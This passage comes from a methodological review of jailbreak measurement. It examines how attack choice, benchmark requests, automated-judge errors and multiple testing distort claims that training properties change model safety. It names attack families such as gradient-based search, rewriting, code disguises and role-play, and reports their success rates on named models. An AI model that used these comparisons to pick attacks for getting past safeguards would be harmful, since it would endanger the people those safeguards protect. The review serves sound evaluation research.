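The extra safety training cut the ASR by 23 points under rewriting but raised it by 31 under the gradient-based search, so two studies that each used only one of these attacks would reach opposite conclusions. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the training helped against rewriting because it used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, whereas the search finds strange strings of characters that the training never covered. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They repeated each attack with ten seeds, but each row compares single training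 runs. A swing from −23 to +31 would be very large for run-to-run noise, judging by the small models that Chang and colleagues trained.

Averaging over attack types doesn't solve the problem. If a suite gives attack type c the weight w_c, and the property changes the ASR for that type by τ_c, then the change in the average is

τ = Σ w_c τ_c

The change in average ASR from the extra safety training depends on how the three attack types are weighted, even when the models and their responses stay the same. With equal weights, the average rises by 1.7 points. If rewriting makes up half the suite and the other two types a quarter each, it falls by 4.5 points. If the gradient-based search makes up half, it rises by 9 points.

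The choice of attacks affects the 3-point advantage that Krishna and colleagues found for reasoning models. Nearly half of their probes were role-play prompts, and two of the seven attack classes had a single probe each. If each class gets equal weight, the attack success rate is 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the ordinary ones, so the "modest robustness gain" becomes a slight loss. Equal weights aren't better in principle, since two probes then make up two sevenths of the result, but nobody chose the original weights to match what attackers do either. Because the gaps are small and the effects differ in direction between classes, the average is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

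By contrast, preference training made Tulu 3 less safe against all three types of attack. This finding is much more robust because the direction of the effect is the same however the attack types are weighted.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, found an interaction between released models. They gave each attack up to 100 attempts per request. Random perturbation succeeded on 54.5% of requests with GPT-4o, and on 71% and 92% with OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. For a branching form of iterative rewriting, the order was the opposite: 85% with GPT-4o, and 22.5% and 58% with the GPT-OSS models. The GPT-OSS models reason and GPT-4o doesn't, so a researcher with only one of these attacks could have drawn either conclusion about reasoning. (Neither would be sound, since these models differ in much else.)

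We also can't conclude that reasoning protects models from this kind of search. Krishna and colleagues used the same type of automated search, and it worked far better against the reasoning model in two of their three model pairs.

An attack can also be too strong to reveal differences between models. Another rewriting method succeeded on at least 97% of requests for all five models that He and colleagues tested. Under that attack alone, any training property that distinguishes these models would seem to have almost no effect on the ASR. The average number of attempts until success still ranged from 2.5 to 7.1, so recording it can recover some of the lost information.

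Finally, the attack that works best on one model does not reliably work best on others, even closely related ones. The most successful template usually changed from one of Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs to the next.

### Requests that aren't harmful

The list of requests can represent D poorly. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Without any jailbreak, the models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests, and in some categories with 80% to 94%. Rates this high mean either that the models were remarkably unsafe or that many of the requests were fine to answer.

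Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, be borderline for seven, and clearly not violate it for two. Many requests began with "Can you", so the model could answer yes without doing the task. The adult content category included a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

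Harmless requests in the list can create a treatment effect out of nothing. Let h be the share of requests that are truly harmful. Then

ASR = h × (compliance with harmful requests) + (1 − h) × (compliance with harmless requests)

Suppose two of the ten requests in a test are harmless, but a model refuses both because they sound suspicious. If further training leads it to answer them, its ASR rises by 20 percentage points, although it is no more likely to comply with harmful requests. This could realistically happen, because many treatments, such as fine-tuning on general instructions, aim to make models more helpful.

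Researchers often compare ASRs across categories of request and conclude that a model is more vulnerable to, say, hate speech than to crime. Chouldechova and colleagues object that nobody has matched the categories for difficulty, so the requests in one may be much harder than those in another. The comparison would make sense if the requests came from real use of the system, because it would then show how often each kind of harm occurs in practice.

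Comparing the *same* category before and after training is safer, since its difficulty doesn't change. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with the template attack on Qwen3-4B, before and after extra safety training. After the training, the attack needed much more computing power to succeed on harassment requests, but it became more productive per unit of computing power on cybercrime requests. A suite with many harassment requests would therefore make this training look more effective than it was overall. Such imbalances may partly explain why two benchmarks disagreed about the same fine-tuned Llama model in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues.

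### Does a fixed suite make comparison fair?

A natural reply is that the choice of attacks and requests doesn't matter if every model takes the same test. On this view, even if the test is arbitrary, it is equally arbitrary for every model, and researchers need only the difference between models to tell whether a property helps.

A shared suite removes the crudest mistakes, such as comparing one attempt with 392. Rankings can also be stable when the requests change. Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated their study with a second benchmark of 100 requests, and the models ranked in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. However, they used the same three attacks on both benchmarks, so the result doesn't show whether the order would hold under different attacks.

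Fixed attacks can also fit one model better than another. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 combinations of settings for an attack that disguises requests in a code. The combination that worked best on Mistral-7B succeeded on 81% of requests to that model but only 1% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The combination that worked best on Llama succeeded on 17%. A study that tuned the attack on Mistral and then used the same settings on Llama would make Llama look almost immune. Similarly, if researchers develop a suite of attacks on the original model and then use it on fine-tuned copies, the copies may look safer only because the attacks no longer fit.

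Developers can also train a model on the test itself. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that ends up in a newer system's training data, so the same procedure no longer measures the same thing. If the data for a safety treatment contain the test suite's own templates, the treated model will do well on them whether or not it has become safer in general. A defense that works against known attacks may also fail once attackers adapt. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who designed attacks specifically against 12 published defenses and broke them with success rates above 90%, although the original reports for most of these defenses gave attack success rates near zero.

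*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) acknowledges that an attack success rate may reflect only one configuration of an attack. It submits every request in its original form and in a modified form, and reports both rates and the difference between them. Comparing the two rates also helps with causal questions, because it separates a property that makes a model comply with plain requests from one that makes it easier to trick.

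A fair suite should also give every attack the same budget, but researchers disagree on what to count. He et al. count all calls to the target model, including failed calls and warm-up calls. On Llama-3.1-8B, the branching search had a higher success rate than random perturbation with five calls (60.5% vs. 43.5%) but a lower one with 100 (91.5% vs. 96%). They therefore recommend reporting the whole curve of success against budget, which would also show where the curves for two models cross.

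Ehghaghi and colleagues count the computing power an attack uses, since one step of a gradient-based search can use far more than one use of a template. He and colleagues object that nobody outside the company can measure this for a closed model, and that companies restrict calls, for example by suspending accounts. That makes calls the better measure for a commercial chatbot. But most studies of training properties use models that anyone can download and run without these restrictions, so computing power is the more realistic limit there.

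Measuring an attack's difficulty by computing power can also mislead, though. To succeed on half the requests, the gradient-based search needed 20 times as much computing power for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as for the one with half a billion. Part of that increase arises because the larger model is about 15 times the size, so each step of the attack takes more computing power. The total doesn't show how many more steps the attack needed, so it doesn't establish that size gives strong protection.

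### Worst case or average

Attackers use whatever works, and they can try again when an attack fails. This is the main argument for judging a model by its worst result. Feng and colleagues make a version of it when they call the attack success rate after many attempts a more faithful measure of operational risk than the rate after one.

Maple and colleagues agree that the highest attack success rate (ASR) is meaningful but point out that it understates the danger, because different settings succeed on different requests. They recommend also reporting the average ASR over settings and the "union coverage", which is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded.

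| Attack and model | Settings | Best setting | Average | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Code, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 3% | 43% |
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 40% | 88% |
| Rewriting, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 52% | 93% |

Union coverage gives each request 36 chances, one per setting, so some of the gain over the best setting may come from repetition rather than variety. Trying the best setting 36 times on each request would show how much comes from repetition. The average across settings is even harder to interpret, because it depends on how many useless settings the researchers included. With Mistral, 15 of the 36 settings of the code attack never succeeded.

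In this table, however, whether Mistral or Qwen3-0.6B looks safer depends on the attack, not on the choice between best, average and union. Mistral is more vulnerable than Qwen3-0.6B to the code attack on all three measures, and less vulnerable to rewriting on all three.

Extra safety training of Qwen3-4B lowered the highest ASR across the three attack types from 98% to 83% but raised the average from 73% to 75%, so the choice of summary does matter here. Whether the training helped depends on whether the attacker can choose among the attacks. It helped against an attacker who only has access through a chat window and so can't run a gradient-based search directly on the model. Someone who has downloaded the model can use all three attack types.

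Noise also inflates worst-case scores. Suppose 20 attacks each have a true ASR of 30%, and a researcher tests each on 100 requests. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 results will average about 39%. This bias cancels out in comparisons between models only if every model faces the same number of attacks with similar noise. And when an attack succeeds on nearly every request, as happened with all five models in the study by He and colleagues, the worst-case score can no longer show any effect of training.

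The worst case under a realistic attack budget is usually the right number for deciding whether to release a model. To support a claim that some property makes models less safe, a study needs to report results for each type of attack, because a single maximum or average can hide opposite effects.

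## Errors of automated judges

A study's attack success rates (ASRs) depend on the judge, even with enough training runs and a fair attack suite. The judge is usually automated because there are too many responses for people to read. Some of its mistakes only make a real difference between models harder to detect, but others can produce different ASRs for two equally safe models.

### From the true rate to the measured one

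Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge calls harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it calls harmful. Let α be the true share of harmful responses, with one attempt per request. The judge flags a fraction TPR of the harmful responses and a fraction FPR of the rest, so the expected result is

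E[ASR] = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A model that never does anything harmful therefore still gets an ASR equal to the FPR.

If the judge has the same error rates on models A and B, subtracting one expected ASR from the other gives

E[ASR_A] − E[ASR_B] = (TPR − FPR) × (α_A − α_B)

If a judge's true positive rate (TPR) is higher than its false positive rate (FPR), and both rates are the same for the two models compared, the measured difference in attack success rate (ASR) has the right direction but is too small, because the true difference is multiplied by TPR − FPR. The judges used in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* miss 16.4% of harmful responses and flag 37.9% of harmless ones, so this factor is 0.457 and a true difference of 10 points would appear as 4.6. If a training property doubled the share of harmful responses from 5% to 10%, the measured ASR would rise only from 40.2% to 42.5%.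 MLCommons chose these judges to miss as few harmful responses as possible, which tends to increase false alarms. It warns against treating the measured rates as precise and instead compares systems with a fixed reference, but adds that the errors may not cancel in every comparison.

They don't cancel if the error rates differ between the models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both:

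| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of harmful responses | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy of the judge | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge's errors account for the entire 14-point gap. Its errors on model A are mostly missed harm, while those on model B are mostly false alarms. Readers could not detect this problem from a paper that reported only the judge's accuracy.

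Anyone who knows the error rates can undo the damage by solving the formula for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (46 − 16) / (76 − 16) = 0.5 for model A and (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 0.5 for model B. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for tests that misclassify some cases.

The correction divides by the difference between the TPR and the FPR, so it becomes unstable when the two are close. With a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%, a 2-point error in the measured ASR becomes a 20-point error in the corrected ASR. The correction can also give impossible values for very safe models. If the measured ASR is 3% and the estimated FPR is 4%, the corrected ASR is negative.

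For a claim about training, what matters is how the error rates change. Write 0 for the original model and 1 for the one with the treatment. The measured change in ASR is then

(TPR₁ − FPR₁)(α₁ − α₀) + α₀(TPR₁ − TPR₀) + (1 − α₀)(FPR₁ − FPR₀)

The first term is the real effect, shrunk as before, and the other two come from changes in the judge's error rates. Suppose the original model gives harmful responses 5% of the time and the treatment doesn't change that. A 5-point rise in the FPR would add 4.75 points to the ASR, while a 5-point rise in the TPR would add only 0.25. When a model rarely misbehaves, a rise in the FPR therefore inflates the ASR much more than an equal rise in the TPR.

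### How training can change a judge's errors

Training properties are likely to affect judges' error rates because they change what a model's responses look like, including their length. Mazeika and colleagues (2024) found in the HarmBench paper that measured attack success rates fall as models write longer responses. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judge errors cause this drop, since adding text to the end of a harmful answer would rarely make it harmless. If they are right, fine-tuning that makes a model write longer responses could make it look safer.

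The best evidence on style comes from Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 responses, half of which human annotators had labeled harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news item and a story. New human labels matched the old ones almost perfectly, so the rewriting had left the harm intact. They then ran four judges on every version.

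| Judge | Harm missed, original | Harm missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The HarmBench judge flagged 55 of the 100 original responses and 39 of the stories, so a model that had merely learned to answer in narrative form would look 16 points safer. Llama Guard flagged 54 of the originals and 58 of the stories, so the same model would look slightly less safe. Each percentage is based on only 50 responses. The largest change, a 24-point rise in missed harm for one judge and one style, amounts to 12 responses. Bullet points made hardly any difference. But only the style changed, so the comparison isolates its effect.

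The coherence of responses also matters, and it often increases with model size. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, people re-checked a tenth of the responses from twelve models. The judge and the humans agreed less on models with higher ASRs (correlation −0.96). Agreement was lowest for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, probably because 31% of its responses were incoherent. The judge's own confidence was a poor indicator of this lower agreement. Only about 80 responses per model were re-checked, and model size varied along with ASR, so the correlation doesn't isolate incoherence as the cause. It does suggest that in a study of model size, the judge is least reliable at one end of the size range.

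Reasoning may have the largest effect. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a large set of multi-turn attacks on five models and had two judges assess the responses.

| Model | ASR, Llama Guard | ASR, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 63% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75% | 80% |

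The first two models can write out their reasoning. Llama Guard rates these two 12 points less safe on average than the other three, while the GPT judge rates them 34 points safer. The same responses could therefore support opposite conclusions about how reasoning affects safety.

Song and colleagues also compared both judges with human labels. The GPT judge agreed with humans on 13% of responses from the DeepSeek model and 14% from Qwen3, but on 91% from GPT-4.1-mini. Llama Guard agreed with humans on at least 77% of each model's responses, although its false positive rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4.1-mini to 60% for the DeepSeek model. Llama Guard is therefore probably more accurate on the DeepSeek model and Qwen3. The size of the GPT judge's error is less certain. Its figures imply that it flagged at most 14% of the human-labelled Qwen3 responses, compared with 48% in the main experiment,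 so the labelled sample or the judge's setup must have differed. Song and colleagues don't explain why the GPT judge did so badly on these two models. Visible reasoning is a plausible guess, but it is untested here.

The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking when reasoning isn't involved. Chouldechova and colleagues point to results by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), who scored the same attack with a rule-based judge and with ChatGPT. The attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with ChatGPT. A judge model may also refuse to score harmful text. For this reason, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) used a judge without safety training.

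### When most alleged jailbreaks are false

Early judges only looked for refusal phrases, so they counted a jailbreak as successful if the model didn't refuse, even when it said nothing useful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) calls these cases "empty jailbreaks" and introduces StrongREJECT, a judge that scores how harmful a response is. It comes as grading instructions for a general language model and as a smaller fine-tuned model.

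*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well the fine-tuned version and four other judges perform under attack. The researchers used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and four models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and Qwen-3-32B. They tried plain requests, iterative rewriting, random perturbation and two gradient-based searches, one of which uses a judge's feedback to improve the attack. Responses that StrongREJECT scored above 0.5 on its scale from 0 to 1 were eligible for human labeling. The researchers collected 6,642 labels on a five-level scale from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counted the upper three levels as harmful.

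People considered 1,437 of these responses (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. The paper's text evidently swaps the two percentages. It also reports that the number of responses falls from each level to the next, so the two harmless levels must hold at least two fifths of the responses, which is more than the 22% it gives for them.

StrongREJECT had a precision of 22% on this sample, meaning that about four in five of the responses it flagged as jailbreaks were not really harmful.

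The researchers then tested the other four judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for every combination of model and attack. Average accuracy was between 50% and 60%, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied with both the model and the attack. For plain requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on the larger Gemma model. Responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall.

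Moving the threshold didn't help much. One judge, JailJudge, gives each response a score. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one 64% of the time under the ordinary gradient-based search and 48% of the time under the version that uses a judge's feedback.

The paper also corrected the attack success rates (ASRs) by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In its main example, this correction moved random perturbation from the most successful attack to the least successful. An attack can apparently rank first because the judge wrongly counts many of its responses as successes.

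### Is it really a coin flip?

The paper's headline claim is that judges are "on average only slightly better than a random coin-flip" in adversarial evaluations. The data don't support this as a claim about overall accuracy, because people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already classified as harmful, which leaves out nearly all the easy cases. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 responses are plain refusals that any judge recognizes. A judge that is right on 55% of the other 1,000 is 95.5% accurate overall, but it would score 55% on a sample without the refusals. In addition, every harmless response in the audit is one that StrongREJECT had misclassified, and similar judges will tend to make similar mistakes.

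Low precision doesn't require a bad judge either. By the definitions above,

precision = TPR × α / (TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α))

If a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, and an attack elicits harm in one response out of 200, the judge's precision is only 18%, although it classifies 98% of responses correctly. Random perturbation used up to 10,000 attempts in the audit, most of which failed, so false positives can outnumber real successes even when the FPR is low.

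The audit can't show how much harm the judges miss, because it has no labels for responses that StrongREJECT classified as safe. The researchers explain that labelling those would have used up their budget on obvious refusals. That is reasonable, but it makes the corrected ASRs too low. For single responses, the true rate is exactly α = ASR × precision / TPR, and the correction omits the division by TPR.

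The low precision is still a serious problem, because an ASR counts the responses that a judge flags. Repeated attempts make it worse, because they raise the chance of at least one false alarm as well as the chance of a real success. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) examined the 20 requests that were hardest to break and found that almost all the jailbreaks the judge flagged on them were false. The judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the responses, and at that rate false alarms alone would give each such request a 76% chance of counting as broken after 100 attempts.

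*A Coin Flip* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If one flagged response in five is a real jailbreak and the judge's errors are independent, ten flagged responses will include at least one real jailbreak 89% of the time. But false alarms cluster on particular requests, so all ten flagged responses to a hard request may be false alarms.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading commercial models by the safety organization FAR.AI, reports a more favorable result. Its evaluator was compared with 600 human labels, including labels for responses it had judged safe. It agreed with the humans 89% of the time and had an FPR of 2.3%, so automated judging of attacks is not always close to chance. Its main weakness was missed harm, as it overlooked 11% of the successful jailbreaks about cyberattacks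 and 33% of those about biology.

Automated judges can err in either direction. Timm and colleagues' evaluator would usually understate the true rate, whereas the judge in Chang and colleagues' experiment roughly doubled it. Timm and colleagues argue that their evaluator's errors don't affect the comparison between companies. Their argument is convincing because they found dozens of widely effective jailbreaks for some models and none for others. It would be much less convincing for a gap of 3 or 4 points between two fine-tuned models.

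### Why voting doesn't fix it

A judge that samples its words at random can give different verdicts on the same response. Taking the majority of several verdicts improves accuracy only on responses that the judge usually gets right. If each verdict has a 70% chance of being right, the majority of five independent verdicts is right 84% of the time, but if the chance is 30%, the majority is right only 16% of the time. As the number of votes grows, the majority settles on the verdict the judge gives most often, even if that verdict is wrong.

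*The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested small judges, with seven to nine billion parameters, that give the same verdict every time. Such a judge can agree with a leading model on nearly 80% of a collection of responses and still detect less than 5% of the successful jailbreaks. High agreement was possible because most of the responses were refusals. The judges tended to classify compliance as evasion, especially when the request was set in a fictional story or in the past tense. Repeating the test would not reveal these errors, because the verdicts would be the same.

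Combining *different* judges is a better idea, since they could correct one another's mistakes, but only to the extent that their mistakes differ. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were still mostly wrong. Judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges had misjudged.

The same researchers offer a benchmark of the 41 requests that judges judged most accurately, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. But dropping the other requests changes what the benchmark measures. If subtle propaganda is hard to judge and explicit violence is easy, a study using only the easy requests no longer estimates how often the model helps with propaganda.

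### How far people agree

All these error rates treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree as well. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

The two researchers who labelled responses for Chang and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.65 on whether the model had refused. If each had called half the responses refusals, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.65 would mean they agreed on about 83% of the responses. Timm and colleagues' experts reached a kappa of 0.80 after labelling ten examples together and refining their instructions.

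*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* points out that such disagreement limits how well any judge can match the labels. It also finds that responses to attacks are harder for people to assess than responses to ordinary requests, particularly when they are encoded or written as stories.

Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from how harm is defined. A response that gives a little relevant information with many warnings counts as harmful on the five-level scale above, but another group might reasonably draw the line one level higher. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most studies never define success precisely, and that a judge's accuracy means little without such a definition.

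Errors in human labels also carry over into the correction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that a true positive rate estimated from imperfect labels measures agreement with the annotator rather than with the truth. Researchers can correct for this if they know the human error rates and if humans and the judge err independently. Independent errors are doubtful for jailbreaks, because a confusing response can mislead both.

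Human annotators' errors can also differ between models, for instance if the annotators know which model was trained on toxic text and expect harmful answers from it. Chang and colleagues guarded against this by hiding the model's identity and the judge's verdict from their two annotators. The annotators also settled their disagreements before their labels were compared with the judge's.

### Combining a few human labels with many automated ones

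Researchers don't have to choose between reading everything and trusting the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the TPR and FPR from a small human-labelled sample and insert them into the correction formula. Their main addition is a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. If p is the measured ASR from n responses, and people have labelled m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

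[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Letting the judge assess more responses shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the number of human labels, and a poor judge makes the denominator small, which inflates all three terms.

A second approach, called prediction-powered inference, starts with the judge's ASR on all responses and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels on the responses that humans also labelled. If the judge's ASR is 46% overall, and the human ASR is 4 points higher than the judge's on a random sample, the estimate is 50%. This method doesn't involve division, so the estimate can't become unstable because of a denominator near zero.

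The example of Chouldechova and colleagues shows what these methods achieve. Assume that people label 200 random responses from each of the two models, and that the judge assesses an unlimited number. The 95% margins of error are then:

| Method | True rate of model A | Difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points | ±9.8 points |
| Correction with TPR and FPR | ±9.2 points | ±12.8 points |
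| Judge plus average human difference | ±6.2 points | ±8.6 points |

With a judge that is 80% accurate, the first correction is less precise than ignoring the judge, and the second is only slightly better. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which their correction is more precise than human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, its accuracy has to exceed about 85%, and just above that level the correction helps only when the true rate is near one half. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on a popular comparison of chatbots, though one did on an easier benchmark. A judge that was right on 95% of both kinds of response would help much more, reducing the second correction's margin for model A to 3.1 points.

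Lee and colleagues prefer the correction that uses TPR and FPR because it stays valid when the labelled sample contains a different share of harmful responses from the rest. This is an advantage for a company that labels one sample and reuses it for months. The second method is valid only if the labelled sample is representative.

This correction doesn't help with the central problem in studies of training, because it assumes that the TPR and FPR are the same in the labelled sample as in the responses being corrected, and a training property can change those rates. If researchers label responses from the original model and use the resulting error rates to correct the fine-tuned one, they bring back the bias they wanted to remove. They need labels from every group of models they compare, including labels for responses that the judge marked as safe. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* recommends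 that people check at least a tenth of the responses in tests of small models, sampling them by model and by the judge's confidence. If researchers sample some kinds of responses more heavily than others, they also have to weight the labels so that the sample still represents what the model wrote.

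## Many tests on few datasets

After measuring the attack success rates (ASRs) of their fine-tuned models, researchers have to work out which property of the training data explains them. Software can measure dozens of properties, including length, toxicity and reading difficulty, in minutes, but each additional dataset requires training and attacking another model. Studies therefore tend to test many properties on few datasets, so some property will nearly always seem to matter.

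### False positives in a set of tests

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so a property with no effect on safety still passes 5% of the time. If thirteen such properties go through thirteen independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is

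1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49%

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The simplest way to control it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With thirteen tests and a threshold of 0.05, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/13, or about 0.0038.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. A researcher might test 100 properties, ten of which affect safety, using independent tests with a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. On average, eight real effects and 4.5 false ones will be significant, so the false discovery rate is about 36%. The family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive, is 99%. A known share of mistakes is acceptable in a shortlist for further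 experiments, but not as the basis for asking developers to filter their data by one particular property.

To control either rate, researchers have to know how many tests there were. This is hard when they can choose among several reasonable analyses, often after seeing some results, a freedom called analytic flexibility. For example, a jailbreak study that could reasonably use any of three attacks, two judges and two ways of counting attempts has twelve possible analyses, even if the paper contains only one.

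Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number pulls a language model's estimates towards it, as it does with people. The versions differed in the model, the system prompt, the handling of outliers and other choices. Depending on the version, the models showed a strong effect, no effect or the opposite effect. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

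Researchers who use automated judges must also choose a model and a prompt, which gives them more ways to reach a spurious finding. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined studies that use language models to label text. In 94.4% of cases where two groups did not truly differ, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference.

None of this requires dishonesty. *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, a paper on brain imaging, describes researchers who adjust their analysis when a result conflicts with earlier studies and stop once the result looks right. They may never realize that they have run several tests.

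### Thirteen features of six datasets

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Misalignment*, asked which features of a fine-tuning dataset make a model easier to attack. They later published a revised version at a conference as *Accidental Vulnerability*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on six datasets. Four were harmless: the general instructions in Alpaca, and questions and answers about electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity. The other two paired harmful requests with compliant answers. They attacked each model with three gradient-based searches, using 80 harmful requests for each. The table shows how many of the 80 succeeded and the average attack success rate (ASR) over the three searches.

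| Fine-tuning data | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11 | 17 | 17 | 18.8% |
| Alpaca | 13 | 19 | 17 | 20.4% |
| Engineering | 12 | 19 | 17 | 20.0% |
| Law | 15 | 19 | 18 | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | 19 | 18 | 21.7% |
| Harmful A | 28 | 40 | 34 | 42.5% |
| Harmful B | 45 | 56 | 47 | 61.7% |

For each dataset, they measured thirteen features, including the length, readability, sentiment and toxicity of the prompts and responses, and the similarity between prompts and responses. They calculated the rank correlation of each feature with the ASR, and six were significant. Response length had the strongest correlation, at 0.714 (p = 0.00087). The conference version uses features from this step in a section meant to give a "causal explanation" of the vulnerability.

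### Eighteen cases or six

The p-value reveals how many cases went into the calculation. The usual test converts a correlation r from n cases into

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

A correlation of r = 0.714 with n = 18 gives t = 4.08, which corresponds to the published p-value of 0.00087. The 18 cases are presumably six datasets times three attacks. But response length is a property of the dataset, so all three ASRs for a dataset are paired with the same length. Treating them as separate cases is pseudo-replication, and the real number of cases is six.

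With six datasets, one can calculate the p-value by counting. The datasets can be ranked in 720 orders, and 98 of these give a correlation of at least 0.714 in either direction, so the p-value is 98/720, or about 0.14. If thirteen independent features had nothing to do with safety, at least one would still reach a correlation that strong about 85% of the time.

Six datasets are also too few for any of the thirteen features to pass a Bonferroni correction, however large its effect. The corrected threshold is 0.0038, and only a perfect ranking, with a p-value of 2/720 = 0.0028, could get below it. The next best ranking has a p-value of 0.017. In this study even a perfect ranking would fail, because the law and cybersecurity models have the same average ASR, and that tie raises the lowest possible p-value to 0.0056.

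A Bonferroni correction of the published p-values would not have exposed the problem, since five of the six significant features pass it. The correction adjusts for the number of tests but not for errors in the p-values themselves, which are far too small here. For an irrelevant feature, the 18-case calculation gives a significant result for roughly a quarter of all possible orders of the datasets, instead of 5%. Thirteen irrelevant features would therefore produce about three false positives on average.

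### The two harmful datasets

Each attack was tested on 80 requests, so one request changes ASR by 1.25 points. The largest increase for any harmless dataset was 5 points, or only four requests, for law and cybersecurity under the first search. The law model complied with three more requests about copyright (mostly for song lyrics and passages from novels), two more about manipulation and one fewer about cybercrime. Across all three attacks, the original model had 45 successes out of 240, and each harmless dataset added between three and seven.

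The harmful datasets added 57 and 103. Differences among the four harmless datasets account for only about 0.15% of the variance in average ASR across the six datasets, so almost all the variance the features could explain comes from the difference between harmful and harmless data and the difference between the two harmful datasets.

Any feature that happens to set the two harmful datasets apart will therefore look important. The appendix to *Accidental Misalignment* lists the average of every feature for every dataset. The two harmful datasets rank as the top two or the bottom two on all six significant features, and on none of the other seven. With 18 cases, any feature that ranks them this way has a correlation between 0.60 and 0.76 in absolute value and a p-value below 0.01, whatever the order of the other four datasets.

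The last column of the next table gives the correlation with average ASR across the four harmless datasets alone. Lexical variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

| Feature | Harmful datasets | Harmless datasets | Published correlation | Harmless datasets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 123 and 374 | 46 to 105 | 0.71 | −0.11 |
| Prompt toxicity | 0.029 and 0.033 | 0.001 to 0.006 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
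| Response toxicity | 0.016 and 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.004 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Lexical variety of prompts | 0.969 and 0.966 | 0.856 to 0.958 | 0.61 | −0.74 |
| Prompt sentiment | −0.058 and −0.015 | 0.010 to 0.060 | −0.66 | 0.32 |
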